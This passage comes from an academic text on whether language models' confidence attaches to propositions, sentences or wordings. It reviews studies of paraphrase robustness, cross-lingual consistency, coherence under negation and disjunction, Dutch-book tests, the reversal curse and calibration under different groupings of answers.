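In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models from five families, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The methods included string likelihood, the probability of "True", stated percentages and several probes. The researchers left out agreement among sampled answers because their scores for evaluating the methods already require comparing several answers.

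Their first score, robustness, measures how little confidence varies when the prompt is reworded. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence across the prompts that led to equivalent answers. They then averaged this over all questions and subtracted the result from 1. Stability is calculated the same way, but across equivalent answers sampled from a single prompt.

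Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes when the answer means something else. For each question, they sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group with the smallest:

sensitivity = average of | D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest) |

Here D is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. Suppose seven answers are "Paris", each with confidence 0.8, and three are "Lyon", each with confidence 0.3. The difference between the groups is 0.5 and the difference within the larger group is zero, so the sensitivity is 0.5. If the "Lyon" answers also had confidence 0.8, the sensitivity would be zero.

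A simulation shows why sensitivity matters. Xia and colleagues created 100,000 imaginary questions with ten answers each. Every question had its own probability p of getting a right answer, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. One estimator reported p for every answer to the question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its calibration error was only 0.01, because about 70% of the answers it rated at 0.7 were right. Its AUROC was 0.83, because right answers come mostly from easy questions, which get high numbers. The exact value is

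∫₀¹ 2p (2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

where 2p is the density of confidence among right answers, and 2p − p² is the share of wrong answers with confidence below p. The estimator also scored a perfect 1.00 for stability, but its sensitivity was zero.

This estimator gives "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" the same confidence only because it doesn't take the answer as input. It would give "Lyon" the same confidence too, so that confidence can't be a credence that Paris is the capital. At best it is a credence that the model will answer this question correctly, which is a different proposition. To show that confidence follows meaning, a researcher has to show that it stays the same when only the wording changes, and that it changes when the meaning does.

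Most of the real methods passed only the first half of this test. On SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about people and things of varying popularity), robustness ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 and stability from 0.92 to 1.00, but sensitivity never exceeded 0.25.

| Method | Stability, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | Stability, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String likelihood | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
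| Probability of "True" | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe on the question alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The probe in the last row reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers, so it closely resembles the simulated estimator. It also had the best average rank across all measures, with calibration errors of 0.06 and 0.08. Stated percentages did little better than the probe on sensitivity, although the model gives them with its answer already in the context.

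The high stability scores are less impressive than they look. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the score can't fall much below 0.5, and an estimator that guessed 0 or 1 at random still scored 0.72 in the simulation. A score of 0.94 means a typical standard deviation of 0.06, which is what you get if half the answers are given 0.74 and the other half 0.86. The models were also told to give only the answer, so many of the equivalent answers were presumably the same string. The test therefore provides little evidence about pairs like "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", where string likelihoods would differ most.

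Sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because it doesn't measure whether the better answer gets the higher confidence. The random estimator had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as the probability of "True" on SciQ. Unlike the random estimator, the probability of "True" was also stable.

### Answers to reworded questions

Researchers have much more evidence about whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes than about whether its confidence does. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested language models on ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased factual prompts, and found that the models often gave different answers to paraphrases of the same prompt. Those models were far weaker than today's, and the prompts were fill-in-the-blank sentences.

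Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a more careful test on 13 models. They had a language model paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical datasets, and threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if a model judged that both versions requested exactly the same information and an entailment classifier then found that each version followed from the other. The 13 models answered without random sampling.

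Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but individual answers changed far more often than that suggests. GPT-4.1 got conflicting grades for different wordings of 21% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions, and 15% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For Qwen-3 1.7B, the most common grade across wordings differed from the grade for the original wording on 23% of TruthfulQA questions, even though its accuracy was the same by either measure.

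Gains and losses that cancel out, the explanation Faghih and colleagues give for such results, can't fully account for them. Answers to factual questions were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a grade could change without affecting accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen-3 1.7B was right only about 1% of the time, yet its most common grade differed from its original grade on 22% of questions. Nearly all of those changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted. Rewording seems to have affected whether the model attempted an answer, which is arguably closer to confidence than a change from one answer to another.

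Rewording a question can change a model's answer without changing its confidence much. If a model always gives its most probable answer, a drop in that answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the answer, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 might not. So the rate at which answers change doesn't measure how far confidence moved, and it exaggerates small movements on questions where the top two answers are almost equally probable.

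Rewording a question can cause more errors when someone chooses the words for that purpose. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that make other models answer wrongly. They used only questions that the tested model had first answered correctly, and counted an error only if a judge accepted the paraphrase as equivalent. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5 got 10% wrong after a single paraphrase, and 26% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the figures were 55% and 87%. With a paraphraser that lacked this training, Llama's single-paraphrase figure was 34%.

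Stronger models are generally more consistent, so it is risky to apply these flip rates to the best models of late 2026. It is equally risky to infer consistency from high accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that read pathology slides changed 8 to 23% of their answers after a paraphrase, with no detectable change in accuracy.

### Other causes of the changes

Some paraphrases change the question. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points, but a manual check found paraphrases that had added or dropped information. The paraphraser in "Hallucination-R1" receives a reward when the model errs and the judge accepts the paraphrase, so the reward can encourage changes of meaning that the judge misses.

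Human annotators agreed with 92 to 98% of the paraphrase pairs they checked for "Same Question, Different Answers". If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has eight, then 28% of the questions have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.96⁸), assuming that the errors are independent. But a paraphrase that changes the meaning should cause wrong answers from strong models as well as weak ones. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Qwen-3 14B got conflicting grades on 6% of the problems and Qwen-3 0.6B on 27%. Faulty paraphrases probably can't explain most of that difference.

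The scoring method can also make a model seem sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 on a science test by the likelihood of each option, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When another model judged the meaning of its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a similar problem in their own software. Their scorer looked for the answer's letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, so measured accuracy fell sharply when a prompt asked for reasoning first. Changing the scorer largely fixed the problem.

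Scoring doesn't explain all of the changes. When human graders checked a sample of the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, the answers to 27% of the questions still switched between right and wrong across the 12 templates. Hua and colleagues emphasize the 73% of questions where this didn't happen. A steady average is enough for ranking models, but it doesn't show what a model believes about a particular question, because the answer to that question may still change with the wording.

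Sampling noise is easier to rule out. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

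These rates also indicate how far the model's confidence moved. Let p be the probability of a correct answer after a given wording. Two answers to that wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For answers to two different wordings, the average probability of disagreement is higher by twice the variance of p across wordings:

0.172 − 0.066 = 2 Var(p), so Var(p) = 0.053

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.23. A question would vary this much if the model answered it correctly 90% of the time with half the wordings and 44% with the other half. Because the figure comes from the average variance over all questions, confidence may barely change on most of them and change a lot on a few. Wording still has a substantial effect on the share of sampled answers, which is one of the standard measures of confidence.

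Vision-language models that score a trajectory against a written instruction show an even larger contrast. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), the standard deviation of the scores was 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction and 0.09 across repeated calls with the same wording.

A question's wording can also be evidence about its answer. Someone who asks "Isn't Lyon the capital of France?" seems to think that it is, and a listener who knows little about France might reasonably become more confident in Lyon. Even the possible-worlds view would allow this change, because it responds to new information. This explanation works for leading questions, but it is hard to see what a listener could learn from "Which city is France's capital?" that they couldn't learn from "What is the capital of France?" Wu and colleagues also changed models' answers by putting irrelevant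 remarks before questions, though they had chosen remarks that didn't support any answer.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, varied wording and evidence separately. In one example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and after the prompt is reworded it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases express the same recommendation, and their combined probability is still 0.60. In experiments on two models, Dixon combined the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning and then calibrated the results. The calibrated probabilities stayed largely stable under paraphrase and responded to changes in the evidence. They also changed with the order of the evidence, even though the same facts should support the same conclusion in any order.

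Dixon also proves a result about the Minimal Assent Connection, which ignores evasive replies. Suppose assent and dissent together make up at least a share m of the output probability under both wordings. If rewording moves an amount δ of the output probability, the resulting credence can change by as much as 2δ/m, up to a maximum of 1. For example, the model that evades 99% of the time gives assent a probability of 0.009 and dissent 0.001. If rewording changes these to 0.006 and 0.004, the model's credence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, although only 0.003 of the output probability has moved.

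### Wording effects in people

People's answers also depend on wording. Survey researchers have found that more respondents say a government should "not allow" something than say it should "forbid" it. Few people conclude from this that opinions are about sentences rather than what the sentences mean. The usual explanations are that "forbid" sounds harsher, or that respondents with weak opinions form an answer on the spot. Something similar to either could happen in a language model.

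The comparison is limited because surveys of this kind usually give each wording to a different group of people, since respondents who see both may try to be consistent. The surveys therefore show a difference between groups, not two credences in one person. With a language model, a researcher can put every wording to the same model in separate conversations. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a way to do this with survey questions. The researcher asks each question with ten random seeds and a single wording, then with 30 wordings and the temperature at zero, and compares the two standard deviations. However, some of the 30 wordings change the persona in the prompt, so they are more than paraphrases.

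### The same question in another language

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase, because the two sentences may have no words in common. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models on matching questions in English and 13 other languages. Researchers had trained the models to give a probability for each answer option. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by 1.8. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

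These results are a problem for the paraphrase view. If a Tamil question and its English original have the same meaning, the model should be equally confident in the same answer to both. But the models got more of the Tamil questions wrong, so keeping their English confidence would have made them even more overconfident. Stalnaker's idea that one can be uncertain what a sentence means could explain this. A model can be sure of a fact but unsure whether the Tamil sentence states it, and the probability it gives an option would reflect both. On this account, a lower probability in Tamil doesn't show that the model is less confident of the fact.

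The averages don't show how far confidence in any one answer moved, since they use whichever option the model preferred in each language. Results also depend on the translator. On one test of inference, models scored 91.2% in English, 87.1% on translations by a language model and 81.2% on human translations of the same items. Du and colleagues suggest that the machine translations stay closer to the English. If so, the apparent effect of language is partly due to style.

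How much confidence varies between languages also depends on how it is measured. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that stated confidence varies more between languages than confidence from token probabilities or repeated samples. This may reflect how models produce percentages in each language more than what they believe. But sampled answers also differ systematically between languages, according to *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), which translated four models' answers into English and compared how often each appeared.

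Agreement between languages can be misleading because high accuracy alone produces it. A model that is right 95% of the time in each of two languages must be right in both at least 90% of the time. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares methods only among pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong, or split. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it still judges correctly in translation. That measure suits a fact-checker, but it ignores consistent mistakes, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital in both English and German, which are also evidence of a shared belief.

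Some failures across languages resemble the case of Pierre, who didn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely recall a fact consistently in two languages unless they represent the people or places in it the same way in both. When a model represents a city differently in each language, a defender of Frege can say that it has two ways of thinking of the city, and so two thoughts. It would then be reasonable for the model's confidence to differ between the two sentences, and the mistake would be to put them in one paraphrase class.

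### Results that would favor each view

If differences between wordings were just random error around a single credence, pooling answers to several paraphrases should estimate that credence better than repeating one wording. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on six sets of tasks. On all six, agreement across paraphrases was slightly worse than agreement across repeated samples at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, for example, the AUROC was 0.773 for paraphrases and 0.792 for repeated samples. This is some evidence against treating wordings as interchangeable, though they warn that paraphrasing can change a prompt's meaning, which would also produce this result.

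A better test would combine the designs of the two main studies. Xia and colleagues measured confidence but kept the question fixed, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question but recorded only answers. A researcher could give a model many checked paraphrases of a question and, after each, measure its confidence in one right answer and one wrong answer, the same two each time. The results would support the paraphrase view if confidence in each answer varied no more across wordings than across repeated measurements, and differed clearly between the two answers. They would support the sentence view if each wording had its own stable confidence level that predicted later answers better than the average across wordings did. They would favor the fragment view if confidence clustered by kinds of prompt chosen in advance.

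The result may depend on what the researcher measures. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that stock phrases such as "Simply put" had little effect on the activations that separate right answers from wrong ones. The result may also depend on training. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases and tested it on reworded factual questions. The share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6% to 17%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38% to 35%. The model became more consistent, apparently without learning new facts, so a model that fits the sentence view might fit the paraphrase view after further training.

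Results about paraphrases cannot show whether the paraphrase view or the possible-worlds view is correct, because on both views paraphrases express the same proposition. The views differ on sentences that are logically related but have different meanings.

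## Whether confidence respects negation, disjunction and entailment

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to "It will rain in Bergen tomorrow" and 0.60 to "It will not rain in Bergen tomorrow". If each probability is the price in dollars at which the model would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true, someone can sell it both bets for $1.30. Exactly one bet pays out, so the model loses $0.30 whatever the weather. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the other person could make a certain profit by buying both bets from the model. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

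If propositions are sets of possible worlds, every world belongs to exactly one of these two sets, so a single distribution must give the two sentences credences that sum to 1. The numbers 0.70 and 0.60 must then come from separate fragments or from a faulty readout. On the sentence and paraphrase views, the model can really have both credences. It is then either irrational or, like a logical inductor, still making its credences coherent.

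Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used this theorem to test 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to 0.7833, so a trader can buy bets on the parts, sell a bet on the whole, and keep the difference.

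The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Bergen example would yield 0.15 on this scale. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measure the coherence of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

A fair test of whether a model's confidence respects these logical relations has to measure the model's assent to a sentence. String likelihoods can't pass the test, because all strings share a total probability of 1. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) describes a language with only four sentences: p, not-p, an unrelated q, and "p or not-p". If p and q each have a probability of 1/4 and not-p has 0, then "p or not-p" can have at most 1/2, although it is certain to be true.

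### A claim and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran such a test on 160 items. In 100 of them, the model had to say whether a premise entailed a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it had to say whether medical passages supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. Every prompt stated that exactly one of three labels applied. For each label X, the researchers asked both "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs of questions.

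They measured Qwen3.8-27B's confidence in two ways, by the probability of "yes" as the first token of its reply and by a probability it stated in writing. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

| Readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
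| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |

With the first-token readout, Qwen gave an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". The second figure would be 0.89 if the two were consistent. Misread double negatives, such as "not contradiction", can't explain this gap, because the average miss rose to 0.385 when Li and colleagues removed the labels that produce them.

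The size of the incoherence depends heavily on the readout. Qwen's first-token probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to 0.74 on average, while its stated probabilities summed to 1.05. If Qwen has one coherent set of credences, at least one readout distorts it. The stated probabilities can also easily be coherent, because about 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. A pair sums to exactly 1 whenever one sentence gets 0.95 and the other gets 0.05, but to 1.90 when both get 0.95.

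A general preference for "yes" or "no" could produce some of these results. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One type of question was whether "probably A and B" implies "probably A", which it does. Most models leaned toward one answer whatever the inference. The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was "yes" and those whose right answer was "no", and used the lower figure as its score. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. Rewordings such as replacing "incorrect" with "not correct" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

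A model biased toward answering "no" will tend to reject both a claim and its negation, even if its credence in the claim is sound. But a uniform bias doesn't fully explain Qwen's answers, since the average miss was 0.477 for "entailment" and only about 0.11 for "contradiction".

These results don't apply to all models. Li and colleagues ran Qwen without step-by-step reasoning, and they cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. They also used only one wording for each question. Rewording alone can change a model's confidence, as the evidence on paraphrases showed, so some of the smaller errors may have little to do with negation.

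### One event described with "not" and with "or"

If exactly one of the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction applies, "the label is not entailment" and "the label is either neutral or contradiction" are true in the same situations. They aren't obviously paraphrases, because one contains a negation and the other a disjunction. On the structured account, they express different propositions, and a model that gives them different credences has failed to draw an inference. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the two sentences express the same proposition within the situations the prompt allows, so a difference in credence needs another explanation.

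Li and colleagues asked the models for the probability that a label doesn't apply, worded once with "not" and once with "or" between the other two labels. The two probabilities differed by 0.106 on average for Qwen's first-token readout and by 0.060 for Jev. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so a coherent model's probabilities that each label doesn't apply must average 2/3. Qwen's averaged about 0.50 with "not" and 0.43 with "or", so the word "not" wasn't the main source of its error.

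People also give different probabilities to different descriptions of one event, but they usually judge an event more likely when the alternatives it includes are spelled out. Support theory, a psychological account of such judgments, predicts this. Qwen and Jev both gave the spelled-out version a lower probability. The theory also predicts that people's probabilities for three exhaustive alternatives will add up to more than 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 when each label had its own question, but Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to 0.71.

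The models did better on entailment. If the label is neutral, it isn't entailment, so "the label is neutral" should never get a higher probability than "the label is not entailment". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks and Qwen's first-token readout in 14.5%. This test is lenient, however, because a statement that a label doesn't apply is true twice as often as a statement that one does. A model can therefore usually get the order right without connecting the two statements.

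### Coherence without commitment

A model can avoid contradicting itself by endorsing nothing. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, then whether its negation followed. Let p(φ) and p(¬φ) be the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions. Their commitment score is the sum, and they count a violation only when it exceeds 1:

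c = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

violation = max(0, c − 1)

If a model gives 0.05 to both questions, c is 0.10 and the violation is zero. If it gives 0.9 to both, c is 1.8 and the violation is 0.8.

Ranking the four models in the main test by average violation alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, at 0.025, although it reached a verdict on only 7.4% of the 204 examples (about 15). Its average commitment was 0.115, compared with 1.698 for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had a violation on every example.

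Rejecting both questions is correct when the premises entail neither the conclusion nor its negation. For example, "It is raining" entails neither "It is Tuesday" nor "It is not Tuesday". But Qwen2.5-3B also rejected both questions on more than 90% of the examples where the premises did entail one or the other.

The same scoring rule would be wrong for the label questions. Either the label is entailment or it isn't, so a model that gives a low probability to both sentences is incoherent. A rule that counts only sums above 1 as errors would miss all 196 of Qwen3.8-27B's double rejections. Counting sums below 1 as well would catch them, but Li and colleagues note that a model can pass all their tests by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation, regardless of the item.

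Extreme confidence can also produce coherence without much knowledge. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found that Qwen2.5-7B looked almost perfectly coherent on a pooled measure, with a median guaranteed profit of only 0.0001 from betting against its probabilities. But it gave probabilities near 0 or 1 to almost everything, including claims about fictional things. Coherence is therefore evidence of belief only if the model's confidence also varies with the information it has about each claim.

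### Belief in the company of other claims

Negation tests compare a claim with one other sentence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead examines how well a belief holds up alongside everything else the model finds plausible. In its example, a model gives the same probability to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. This makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

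They define the graded belief stability of a believed claim P as

γ(P) = share of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here x ranges over all the other claims in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such claims and the model's confidence in P stays above t given 176 of them, taken one at a time, P's stability is 0.88.

To estimate these quantities, Dies and colleagues trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" examples were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. A statement counted as a belief if the probe gave "true" the highest probability of the three classes, and t was the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. For conditional probabilities, a second probe scored sentences of the form "Given x, P".

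Tests of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters covered the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. In a typical model, a belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability (46% for cities, 39% for drugs and 47% for words). Mean stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words.

They also checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could all come from one underlying distribution. At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent, but most were close. Making them coherent typically required adjusting each probability by 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. By comparison, correcting Qwen3.8-27B's average first-token miss of 0.293 would require changing each of the two probabilities by about 0.15. The tests aren't equivalent, though, because none of the stability study's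 conditions compares a claim with its negation.

The probes probably don't measure only what the models believe. Dies and colleagues trained them on labels for what is true, so if a model believes a false training statement, training pushes the probe away from the model's belief. The probes do have to work from the model's activations, and they can classify a false statement about an unfamiliar city as a belief. But the labels for "Given x, P" came from a truth table, and two accurate probes trained on logically consistent labels would be nearly coherent with each other even if the model had never connected x with P. Some of the coherence may therefore come from the probes rather than the model. The researchers describe the scores as estimates based on the model's representations, not direct observations of a unique credence.

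The stability scores also need careful interpretation. Most pairs of claims about cities are unrelated, so learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change confidence that Oslo is in Norway. If confidence does drop, that may be another effect of irrelevant text. It may also reflect doubt about Surat, because under their truth table "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false, which lowers the score for "true". The stability scores moved close to 1 under a second method that leaves out cases where the conditional has no truth value.

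The best evidence that stability is a property of the models comes from how they answered when challenged. The researchers matched beliefs with similar probabilities and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the typical difference was only 0.01 to 0.03 and was clearly above zero in just 11 combinations.

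### Facts that don't carry over to their converses and consequences

A model can also learn a fact without being able to use what follows from it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model answered 96.7% of questions correctly when they followed the order of the training sentence, but only 0.1% when they reversed it. In a related test, where the training sentences put the name before the description, the model gave the right name no higher probability after the description than a random name.

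GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. The problem disappeared when the prompt included the original fact, so GPT-4 could make the inference even though it hadn't learned the reversed fact in training.

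"Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" are true in the same situations, and most people would call them paraphrases. If the ability to name someone is a good measure of belief, the failure is a problem for both the paraphrase view and the possible-worlds view.

Newer results suggest that models can store a fact and still have trouble recalling it in reverse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. When the models only had to pick the right answer from a list, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. A model may thus give "Uriah Hawthorne" a tiny probability as an answer and still judge the complete sentence true in either order.

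Training a model to recall a fact in both directions doesn't necessarily make it represent the two directions as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which forces them to predict each part of a fact from the other. The models then answered many reverse questions correctly, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 45% of those about invented celebrities right. But a model's internal state for a fact was still far from its state for the same fact in reverse. A simple classifier couldn't distinguish the difference between these two states from the difference between the states for two unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored each fact twice, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. A model may therefore be equally confident in both sentences because it learned each one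 separately, rather than because it has a single belief that both express.

A related failure occurs when researchers edit a fact in a model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edit should bring about further changes, called ripple effects, but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them. The problem was still open when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addressed it. These failures are weaker evidence about belief than the reversal curse, because an edit changes a model's weights directly and may alter little more than what the model writes about the tower.

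### Fragments or separate sentences

Asking related questions in one prompt can help distinguish a model with fragmented beliefs from one with a separate credence in each sentence. Only the second should still contradict itself when the questions appear together.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges of returns in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Averaging over repeated answers to separate prompts reduced it much less, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. These results fit fragmentation well. But a model that has just written 0.62 for a claim can write 0.38 for its negation by subtraction, so the combined prompt may create coherence that wasn't already there.

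Another of their results is harder to explain with fragments. They added an irrelevant note to every question, such as a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and most of the notes made the answers less coherent. If a note had only moved the model into another fragment, all the questions with that note would have reached the same fragment, and the answers should have been as coherent as before.

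Jev's average error on negations was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions separately or in one request. This match would be evidence against fragmentation if Jev processed the questions together, but its design isn't public and it may process each one alone.

Differences between formats look more like fragments. Dragonevskiy compared yes-or-no questions in Russian with true-or-false questions in English. For Qwen2.5-7B, 13.3% of claims had confidences more than 0.5 apart in the two formats. Training on text gives a reason to expect this. Suppose half the writers in a body of text assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it write 80% of the text in one style and those who deny it write 80% of the text in another. A perfect predictor will give the claim 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. Both are correct predictions about the text, and within each style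 the confidences in the claim and its negation add up to 1, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

Fragmentation is a poor explanation for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token answers about labels. The paired prompts contained the same passage and definitions, and differed only in the word "not". Any fragments broad enough to be testable would include both prompts in the same fragment, so the average miss of 0.293 must come from separate credences in the two sentences or from the readout.

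New evidence could help distinguish between those explanations. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation, and a researcher adds a passage that supports the claim. If the numbers change to 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is still 0.7, which suggests a single credence and a constant bias toward answering "no". If the first number rises and the second stays at 0.4, the model is treating the two sentences as separate.

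## What a claim of calibration says under each way of grouping answers

Calibration concerns how well a model's confidences fit the facts. Which outputs count as one answer matters as much to calibration as it does to coherence, which concerns how those confidences fit together. Both the confidence and the verdict that an answer was right apply to a group of outputs, so if two researchers group the same outputs differently, one can correctly report that the model is calibrated and the other that it isn't.

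### Years and decades

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about when something happened. On every question, the model gives its top year a probability of 0.30 and its top decade 0.80, where a decade's probability is the total for its ten years. The top year is right 45 times and the top decade 80 times. The model is therefore underconfident about years and calibrated about decades. If the top year had instead been right 30 times and the top decade 60, the model would have been calibrated about years and overconfident about decades.

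The researcher could also group answers more finely, treating each string as a separate answer. Suppose the 0.30 consists of 0.20 for "1987" and 0.10 for "It was 1987". If any string that names the right year counts as correct, an answer with a confidence of 0.20 is right 45% of the time. The model looks even more underconfident only because it has two wordings for one answer. A stricter researcher might accept only the exact string in the answer key, which would measure how well the model predicts the key's wording.

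On the possible-worlds view, no single grouping is the right one. "It happened in 1987" and "It happened in the 1980s" are different propositions that can both be true, and the model has a credence in each, so a researcher who claims that a model is calibrated has to specify which propositions they tested. The paraphrase view groups wordings that give the same answer, but the question "When did it happen?" doesn't settle whether the answer is a year or a decade.

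### A definition that includes the grouping

Nakkiran and colleagues make the grouping part of the definition of calibration. As in the calculation of semantic entropy, a collapsing function B sorts the outputs into K classes, and each class k gets the total probability of its strings, π(k). Write k* for the class with the highest probability. The model's confidence is π(k*), and its answer is right if B also puts the reference answer y in class k*. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if

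P(B(y) = k* | π(k*) = c) = c, for every confidence c that occurs

So among the questions where the top class gets 0.70, the reference answer must fall in that class 70% of the time.

B can group answers in any way, including by their first letter. A model could be calibrated about first letters, so calibration under a grouping doesn't show that the model's confidence is about the classes in that grouping. Comparing groupings is more informative, because a model can be calibrated under some and not others.

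The definition tests only the top class. Full calibration would require the probabilities of all K classes to be jointly calibrated. A model that was fully calibrated about years would also be calibrated about decades, because a decade's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its years. But Nakkiran and colleagues point out that full calibration is too much to expect in general and, with many classes, computationally infeasible even to estimate. In practice, researchers have to test each grouping separately.

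### What is proved and what is conjectured

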